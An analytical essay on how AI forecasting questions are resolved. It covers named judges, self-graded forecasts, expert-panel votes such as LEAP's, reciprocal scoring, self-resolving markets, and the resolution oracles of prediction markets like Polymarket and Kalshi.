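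A small difference in a judge's strictness can decide the bet. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of satisfying the judge, the images are independent, and the five descriptions are equally hard. The chance that at least one of ten images passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance that at least three of the five descriptions pass is 77%. If a stricter judge would accept only 3% of the same images, these chances fall to 26% and 12%. Someone who knew exactly what the model could draw, but thought the two judges equally likely, would have to forecast about 44%.

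The same arithmetic suggests that the rule was generous to Alexander, because he would usually win even if the model got nine images out of ten wrong. Vitor also came to think the rule was generous shortly after making the bet, but he didn't try to pull out.

When a named judge resolves a question, forecasters have to predict the judge's decision. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Its 85 forecasters gave this a 90% chance, and users of prediction markets gave a similar question 62%. In January 2024 Chen's team accepted only DALL-E 3's cat and farmer, one short of the three successes required, so the Metaculus question resolved No. That gave the 90% forecast a Brier score of 0.81. Some market users were furious, and one called Chen an asshole.

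Chen's team at Surge AI explained its grading in a write-up, which reported that nine of ten cat images passed and that most of the basketballs still looked more orange than red. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* described the new images as fairly convincing but raised the concern that a grader this strict might not consider the ball red enough. It also treated Chen as the official judge, although the bet had named Gwern.

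By then Alexander couldn't reach Chen, so he let the bet run its full length. On 1 June 2025 a reader used ChatGPT 4o to generate images that seemed correct on all five counts at the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Surge's labellers might have been stricter, but the bet no longer depended on the ball.

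The bet was settled on its own terms, but people still disagreed about what the result meant. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming victory on the specifics of the bet. Marcus objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. Alexander had tried a harder description, with a lipstick-wearing fox, a ball, a newspaper headline and a raven carrying a key, and the model still couldn't get it quite right. A careful judge can determine whether a model passed the test, but five pictures are still not a good measure of a general ability.

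### Grading one's own forecasts

Alexander's first verdict, which would have won him the bet, was wrong by the standard that later prevailed. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a more encouraging case of an author acting as judge. In January Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, two in each of five areas. Each pair had an easier task with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, gives their status on 13 August.

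| Area | Task given 80% | Task given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
| Organising | Birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: not met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: not met, but close | Festival-style film of over ten minutes: not met |
| Game design | Passable two-hour visual novel: probably met | Game to rival a named favourite: not met |
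| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 IMO: met | Paper that a top journal or conference could publish: ambiguous |

The prediction about a mathematics paper surprised Cotra most. AI agents had recently found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra had assumed that AI had beaten this prediction. Then readers on X argued that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra conceded that the result was ambiguous but felt that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", because the January forecast had mostly been about the mathematics itself. This reading is more credible than one that favored Cotra's own 20% forecast would be, because it counts against that forecast.

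The birthday party example has the same problem as the Othello one. AI seems able to do each part of the task, but Cotra knew of no public case of an AI organising a whole party. It might be possible with more setup and spending on computation than anyone wants to devote to a child's birthday.

In the January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected some of the tasks to be hard to test and planned to rely on friends who understood current AI well. In August, Cotra delegated much of the work to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The models searched for evidence and gave verdicts, which Cotra accepted or overruled. Fable and Sol agreed on the games. On the party, Fable judged that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened yet. Fable also judged at first that AI had managed the four-minute film, but when Cotra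 asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Fable was therefore the more generous grader twice, though two cases are too few to show a habit. It was also grading some of its own work, since its completion of Pokémon FireRed in June was part of the evidence for the first prediction. Language models can be good at routine rulings. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports about 95% accuracy for one such system. But asking for examples was probably the more important check here, because it would have worked on a human grader too.

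The criterion for Slay the Spire 2 also changed. The January text compared the AI with "a top player", whereas the version that Cotra graded in August specified a top player with 50 hours of practice. The new standard is clearer and perhaps easier to meet. The change made no difference this time because the AI agents' results were far below both standards.

The two unsettled items matter a good deal to the final score. Each will have a Brier score of either 0.04 or 0.64, depending on whether it is ruled Yes or No, and that difference changes the average over ten predictions by 0.06. Together, the two rulings can change the average by 0.12, compared with the average of 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with these probabilities would expect.

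Forecasters have a harder time grading their own forecast when it is a story. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the part of its scenario *AI 2027* that covered 2025, and concluded that progress on the measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Readers asked how the group could grade a prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was ahead, and what it had meant by models that companies update "frequently". One reader put the overall figure at 75–80%.

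The authors thought one of their grades was arguably too harsh. They had written the scenario before a study by the evaluation group METR lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. By late 2025 they thought the speed-up had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. A grader would therefore see almost no progress when comparing that level with the original assumption, but quite a lot when measuring growth from the revised estimate.

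Eli Lifland's position in the AI Digest survey was different because other people's rankings depended on the rulings. Lifland also chose the scoring method, which AI Futures Project gives as a second reason for Lifland's anonymity on the leaderboard. Anonymity meant Lifland couldn't get public credit for a good rank. But a ruling could still favor Lifland's own forecasts, and three colleagues appeared on the leaderboard by name, in 10th, 16th and 41st place. Nothing suggests that this influenced any decision. Still, given how the CBRN ruling changed, the result would have been easier to trust if a second judge with no forecasts in the survey had been involved.

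Parties to a disagreement can sometimes judge it well. Manifold's market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad dispute was to resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. An acknowledgement from Christiano, who had put the chance below 8%, would be strong evidence because he would be conceding the point, while one from Yudkowsky, who had said more than 16%, would be much weaker. Requiring Christiano's acknowledgement would have avoided relying on the weaker evidence, at the risk that he might never concede even if he had lost.

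### Judges with no forecast of their own

An outside judge has no forecast to defend but can still be hard to predict. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 specialists and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question is still pending.

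Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, lists the later dates too.

| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, yet the superforecasters' median rises by 54 points between 2050 and 2100. Unless the criteria let someone else judge in Bostrom's place, many of them were probably forecasting AGI itself rather than Bostrom's judgment of it. The 9% should also carry little weight, because it comes from five people.

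A survey after the tournament suggests how much the choice of judge may matter. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median probability of this by 2070 was 13%, compared with 20.5% in the tournament for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. For domain experts, the figures were 20% and 46%. The survey and tournament groups overlapped only partly, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Still, the natural explanation is that forecasters expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard than the survey's definition.

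A named judge's statements may also need interpretation. If Bostrom said in an interview that today's models are "basically AGI", someone else would have to decide whether that counted as an affirmation.

Far more money was at stake in the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025. It required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or define AGI.

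Requiring outside verification was reasonable, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist. But forecasters had to predict both whether OpenAI would make a declaration and whether the panel would accept it. If OpenAI had a 20% chance of making a declaration by some date, and the panel a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance of a verified declaration was 10%, regardless of what AI could do by then.

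In April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, subject to a cap. A finding of AGI would no longer end the payments early, so the companies had much less reason to seek one. A forecasting question that relied on the panel would then have had an outdated criterion, even though its wording, and perhaps the state of AI, hadn't changed.

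### Which safeguards answer which objections

Naming the judge in advance helps with the objection that forecasters must predict how a person will rule. They can study that person's earlier rulings, and nobody can pick a sympathetic judge once the evidence is in. But the judge must still be available when the question resolves, and Chen became unreachable within a year of the second verdict. Long-running questions therefore need a named substitute or a rule for choosing one.

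Written reasons help more with drifting standards. A judge who has explained why an orange ball fails can't quietly accept one next year, and a successor can follow the same reasoning. Parallel Forecast's council would have recorded verdicts without requiring reasons, so later forecasters would have known who won but not what standard the council applied. Giving reasons does expose judges to pressure, as the abuse of Chen shows. The council planned to publish its membership but possibly keep its discussions unattributed, which is one way to limit that pressure. A panel that did this could still publish a joint explanation.

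A panel with an odd number of judges avoids ties if nobody abstains, and it limits the effect of any one judge's quirks. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of ruling correctly, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three judges and 94% with five. The gain shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. Members of the Parallel Forecast council would all have read a briefing from the same organisers, so an omission in it could have misled the whole panel.

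More judges won't help if they all want the same answer. Recusal addresses this by leaving the ruling to someone who has no forecast or bet on the question and no close colleague on the leaderboard. Such people can be hard to find in a field as small as AI forecasting, because those who know enough to judge a question have often already forecast it. If nobody suitable is available, the next best option is probably for judges with a stake to disclose their forecasts and for an outsider to review any ruling that improves their scores.

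## Surveys settled by a later vote of experts

A *panel-vote question* asks how a panel of experts will vote at a later date, and that vote settles the answer. An example is "What share of this panel will agree in 2030 that AI has transformed science?" Such questions are easier to resolve because someone only has to count the votes, even if nobody agrees on what "transformed" means. However, most readers are more interested in AI's effect on science than in the panel's opinion of it.

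### The panel and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament with the question about Nick Bostrom, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer for comparison. In the first three surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. When a question asks for a quantity, the experts usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles to show how unsure they are.

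Most LEAP questions depend on outside data, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars provide. Some use an expert panel as a fallback. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* copies a LEAP question whose answer will come from a future edition of a study by the St. Louis Fed, or from a similar study selected by a panel that the institute appoints. The panel's choice under this successor clause could matter a good deal, because estimates of the share vary. LEAP showed respondents a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a working paper, and a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

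The panel has a much larger role in the three-scenario question, which describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them. Respondents predict what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

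The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues used averages here because the three figures have to add up to 100%, and medians might not.

The institute plans to run monthly surveys through 2028, so it will have to bring the panel back for the vote. The people who reply may not be the ones who made the forecasts.

### A share of votes is not a probability

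In the first public version of the white paper, dated 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted the share of votes that scenario would receive, which can be very different from the probability that it is the closest match.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a future in which 90% of the panel votes "rapid", and a 70% chance of one in which only 5% does. According to the pseudonymous blogger titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error. The best answer under that rule is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

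0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5% = 30.5%

This is very close to the 30% chance of the rapid future, but only because the two kinds of stray vote nearly cancel out. Now suppose that 25% of the panel would vote "rapid" in the second future. The best answer becomes

0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 25% = 44.5%

although the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed at all.

A stray vote of 25% is plausible. In the discussion of the survey, Murphy said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, while one critic considered it close to AGI. People who disagree this much about the lowest scenario could easily split over the other two in 2030.

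The same arithmetic can be run backwards to estimate the probability the experts gave to rapid progress, but the answer depends heavily on the votes they expected. If they expected a vote of 90% in the rapid future and 5% in the other, a predicted share of 23% implies a 21% chance of rapid progress. If they expected 90% and 20%, it implies a 4% chance, and if they expected 70% and 2%, it implies 31%. With 90% and 25%, no probability fits, because even someone who thought rapid progress impossible would predict a share of 25%.

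The white paper also reports that 23% of experts gave a median forecast that AI would score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. Readers could easily confuse this figure with the other 23%, which is not a share of experts.

### The criticism and the correction

The first published objection was Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the white paper's release. Bouchard at first objected to the scenarios themselves, arguing that the slow one was so ambitious that respondents who expected little progress had no suitable option, and that its position at the bottom of the scale might have pulled their answers upwards. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario.

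That reply is adequate for scoring, because the forecasters knew that panellists voting in 2030 would have to pick "slow" even if AI had stalled completely. It is less adequate for readers, who may take a vote for "slow" to mean that AI can do what the slow scenario describes. It also doesn't rule out an effect on the answers. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people responded in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they responded in the form "1 in X" and were given some examples of unlikely events.

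On 20 November Bouchard added the objection about shares and probabilities, and illustrated it with a volcano. If a survey asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again, the true figure would be close to either 0% or 100%. Bouchard reasoned that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should therefore answer 100%. Under squared error, however, the best answer is 51%, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes. The share and the probability coincide here because all the experts would agree and be right. The example still shows that a careful reader who hasn't considered the scoring rule can arrive at a very different number.

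The table applies each of these readings to the forecaster who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress.

| What the respondent reports | If 5% vote "rapid" in the other future | If 25% do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | 30% | 30% |
| Average expected share for "rapid" | 30.5% | 44.5% |
| Most likely share for "rapid" | 5% | 25% |

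By 2 December the institute had corrected the white paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal published a full account of the error, after discussing it with Murphy and Ezra Karger, another of the white paper's authors. titotal pointed out that the original paper contained three different questions: the survey asked for a share of votes, a footnote described the probability of a vote, and the main text reported the probability of a scenario.

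Correcting the description could not fix the answers respondents had already given. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted missing that the question was about a percentage of the panel and thinking it was about the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to predict. If the paper's authors and a superforecaster could both mix up the versions, many other respondents probably did too, especially among the general public. The 23% is therefore probably an average of answers to at least two questions, in unknown proportions.

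Karger objected that this error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. The blogger accepted this, and it seems fair. However, only a handful of the 18 questions in the first three surveys were about AI progress in general, and the institute had used the 23% to contrast its experts with the leaders of AI companies. People who wanted one number from the report were quite likely to choose the 23%.

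### The case for asking about the panel

The institute could have avoided the confusion by asking each expert for the probability of rapid progress. It chose not to, mainly because nobody could score the answers if people in 2030 disagreed about which scenario had happened. A vote gives a definite result, which the institute can use to compare forecasters and reward the accurate ones.

Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what the other experts will say is more useful, because the answer separates Bob's opinion from the panel's and a researcher can reward Bob for getting it right. In response, titotal imagined two people who both give the panel a 50% chance of choosing "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it. The other thinks panellists vote at random. The single question therefore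 can't separate a view about AI from a view about the panel.

The proposed remedy is to ask respondents first for their own probability of each scenario, and then how they expect the panel to vote. Only the second answer can be scored, but most readers want the first. Asking both makes the survey longer, and Murphy and colleagues have reason to worry about length because tired respondents give worse answers. Still, the extra minute would probably have been worthwhile for the survey's most quotable question.

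### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give a more careful theory of rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They wanted a way to pay forecasters on questions that nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. They recruit people with strong records and divide them into separate teams. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

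An *equilibrium* here is a set of answers in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Truthful answers can be an equilibrium. If I expect the other team to research carefully and report what they find, my best guess at their median is my own best estimate, so I should do the research and report that estimate.

Rewarding agreement can also produce equilibria in which forecasters do little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero without any work. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

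The bad equilibria disappear if Anna is certain to do the work, the others know that someone will, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. The method therefore needs forecasters with good records. The truthful equilibrium also depends on what participants believe about each other, which an organiser can influence but not guarantee.

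Private information causes another difficulty, because a forecaster who finds an obscure article might ignore it, assuming the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

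Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that they could check within weeks, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Prizes depended on accuracy in the first group, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in the second (reciprocal scoring), and on a lottery in the third. On the main measure, standardised so that lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. The accuracy and reciprocal scoring groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did clearly better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes.

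This is good evidence that people will try to match a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence about long-range AI questions, because anyone can look up recent oil prices, and a panel of superforecasters is unlikely to be badly wrong about next month's weather.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

The second study in the same paper shows what can go wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under existing conditions and under 13 hypothetical policies or bundles of policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

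Forecasts for most of the policies could not be checked directly against real outcomes, but the baseline forecasts could. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The reported 2020 toll was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so it was not an extreme surprise, but the agreement between teams did not prove that either was right.

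The scoring rule does nothing to correct such an error, and can punish someone who notices it. Karger and colleagues model forecasters who care partly about the truth, with weight *α*, and partly about the prize for matching others, with weight *π*. Their losses grow with the square of each distance, so the best report is a weighted average:

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected forecast of others)/(*α* + *π*)

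A forecaster who expects others to be unbiased will report honestly, because their own estimate equals the answer they expect from others. But a participant might correctly expect 380,000 deaths while knowing that everyone else will say 280,000. If the prize matters nine times as much to that participant as the truth, their best report is 0.1 × 380,000 + 0.9 × 280,000 = 290,000, and the results will barely reflect what they knew.

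In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that the average difference between their reports and their beliefs was about 15%.

### Markets that settle themselves

A second design scores participants against a forecast that is meant to be better informed than theirs. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and announces a new one. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast stands in for the truth. The final few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid based on whether they moved the forecast towards the last one.

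If the previous forecast was *q*₀, yours is *q* and the last is *r*, you receive

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Moving the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.16 points if the market ends at 70% and loses 0.16 if it ends at 30%. The expected gain is highest when the new forecast, *q*, equals the value you expect for the market's final forecast, *r*.

For an honest participant, that expected *r* equals the probability they already hold. If you believe 60% and later participants reason correctly from your report, what they learn may move the final forecast up or down, but the possible final forecasts should average 60%. You might still gain by exaggerating to push the whole market towards certainty, because the last participant also reads your forecast and the payment rule rewards two people who agree at 95% more than two who agree at 60%.

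Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people forecast after you that your report has little influence on the final forecast. Suppose every participant has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By their formula, 45 further clues are enough to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of your own belief, whatever you report. That number is an upper limit, so fewer might be enough.

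They prove that with enough later participants, truthful reporting is an equilibrium in which anyone who deviates alone expects to do worse. The proof assumes that participants are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same prior beliefs, and that their clues are independent given the true answer. Lazy agreement is less attractive than under reciprocal scoring, because a participant who repeats the previous forecast hasn't improved on it and earns nothing. One odd equilibrium remains, in which everybody swaps the meanings of Yes and No, but real participants are unlikely to coordinate on that.

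Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI. Suppose a company announces an impressive test result from a model that had seen the answers in training, and every participant has read the announcement but knows nothing about the leak. The 45 later participants don't correct the mistake, since they all share it. The market ends at a high forecast and pays the people who helped raise it, whereas in an ordinary market they would lose money once the leak came to light. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments with their mechanism the most important next step, so its performance with real people was still unknown when they wrote.

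LEAP's vote partly fits this theory. Panellists in 2030 will have seen five more years of AI progress than the forecasters of 2025, which makes them a better stand-in for the truth than another team forecasting at the same time. Murphy defended the original description of LEAP's results as probabilities by citing work on reciprocal scoring. In that work, people who forecast deaths predict somebody else's forecast of deaths, so both numbers measure the same thing. But LEAP's forecasters predicted vote shares, and neither theory shows how to convert a predicted vote share for a scenario into the probability of that scenario.

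### The Persuasion Tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used reciprocal scoring on questions where the usual rewards are useless, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for having top forecasters predict each other's judgments on such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money went to participants who made persuasive arguments, correctly predicted intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessed what other people would guess.

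By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had ordinary, checkable answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and specialists had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the mathematics olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
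| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These were forecasts of facts, so they don't test reciprocal scoring directly, but they show that a group with an excellent record can share a large error about AI. If prizes had depended on matching other superforecasters, a superforecaster who correctly expected the olympiad result would have done best to submit the forecast they expected from the others instead of their own.

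Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change, but taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

The institute also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. This is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which relies on choosing a reference group whose judgment is worth copying. Accuracy on questions about 2024 is a reasonable basis for choosing a reference group for questions about 2026, but the tournament's results so far don't show which group to choose for 2100.

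### The eighth wave

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another panel-vote question, from LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. This question is better worded than the first because it clearly requests a probability and has a yes-or-no outcome. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

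The median expert put the chance of such a majority at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The institute's heading shortens this to a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which leaves out the vote and the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, or around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between the published dates. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition of AGI, based on outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so panellists will need to know which definition applies when they vote decades from now.

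The same survey included a more conventional question about METR's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The longest at the survey's launch was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

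On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As with o3's FrontierMath score, the question stayed open. But unless METR revised its tasks or methods, at least half of the public's central forecasts were already too low, with almost eight months to go. The experts' median of 3.4 hours was now only 18 minutes above the record, so the horizon had to grow by about 10% to reach it by December, rather than more than double as it had to on 20 April.

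The published medians don't separate answers given before METR's announcement from those given after it. If nearly everyone had already replied, the medians show what experts thought when the record was half as long, and they were out of date before the institute published them. LEAP had a similar problem in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but results outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts.

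A forecaster also has to predict what METR will measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures may appear some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some models. If a laboratory releases the year's best model in December 2026 and METR doesn't test it until February, the answer could depend on whether the question uses the release date or the measurement date.

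## How prediction markets settle questions about AI

Each prediction market needs a way to resolve questions quickly, because it holds its traders' money until somebody announces an answer. Survey organisers can wait months for METR to test a model. Prediction markets differ in who makes the ruling, who can overturn it, and how much the people involved stand to gain from a wrong ruling.

### Polymarket: a bond, a challenge and a vote

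Polymarket settles most of its markets through an *oracle*, a procedure for reporting the official outcome to a blockchain-based market. A separate project called UMA runs the oracle, which accepts an answer as correct unless someone objects.

According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to object by putting up the same amount. If nobody objects, the market pays out. An objection leads to a new proposal, and if someone objects to that too, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer after a day or two of debate. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle.

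Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward for an unchallenged proposal at $2. A proposer who risks $750 to earn that has to be right 99.7% of the time to break even, so people with no money in the market have little reason to make proposals.

Traders have stronger motives to propose an outcome, and sometimes to propose a false one. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 Yes shares in a market that should resolve No. If the trader proposes Yes and nobody objects, shares that should be worthless pay $10,000. If somebody objects, the trader loses the $750 bond. The false proposal is profitable on average if the chance that nobody objects is above about 7%.

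Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes one such oversight, in which a baseball market resolved wrongly, and notes that the system depends on someone being available to dispute an incorrect proposal. Nechepurenko explains that newer versions of the oracle can restrict proposals to approved addresses. That would make the trick harder, though Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone.

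The token vote has different weaknesses. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that voters submit hidden choices, reveal them later, and forfeit some of their tokens if they chose the losing answer. Hiding the votes makes it harder to copy other people. But the penalty is for disagreeing with the majority, so a voter who is sure the answer is No but expects most others to vote Yes does better by voting Yes. Reciprocal scoring has the same problem, because forecasters earn prizes for matching one another.

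Voting power in UMA is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a review of blockchain-based prediction markets, found that five digital wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that the top 13 controlled over 65%, enough to decide a vote. An attack is profitable if the attacker can win more on Polymarket than their tokens would lose in value.

Polymarket also influences rulings. It can publish "additional context" about a market's rules after trading has begun, as long as this doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications in data on 185,550 questions. Most appeared after the oracle had registered the question but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification can move a price sharply, so anyone who knows about it in advance could profit. The oracle's code also lets administrators pause a market or, under certain conditions, resolve it manually.

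### Kalshi and Manifold

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, rules on its own contracts. Its staff apply the written terms without a bond or a public vote. This removes the risk that a large token holder will use their votes to decide the result, but traders have to trust the exchange's reading of its own rules. Kalshi earns fees whichever side wins, so it has less reason than a trader to favour one answer, though it has a commercial interest in avoiding rulings that anger its customers.

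Markets on a regulated exchange can still be unclearly worded. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Gu, Kagan and colleagues tested betting strategies with real money on Kalshi, a regulated exchange, and dropped one market because its rule was underspecified. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

On Manifold, the person who created a market normally resolves it, and moderators can step in if the creator disappears or makes an obvious mistake. Creators can bet on their own markets, which gives them an interest in the ruling. Manifold uses play money, so the stakes are low, and a creator who cheats will find it hard to attract traders again. Manifold's staff manage some markets.

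The same headline can lead to different rulings on different sites, even if every judge is honest. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* gives the example of markets on New York's highest temperature. Both sites' rules are clear, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport.

### How often people dispute rulings

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) provides the most extensive figures, covering resolved Polymarket markets listed between January 2023 and May 2026. Of the 529,408 markets with a record of the oracle's steps, 1,634 (0.31%) were formally disputed.

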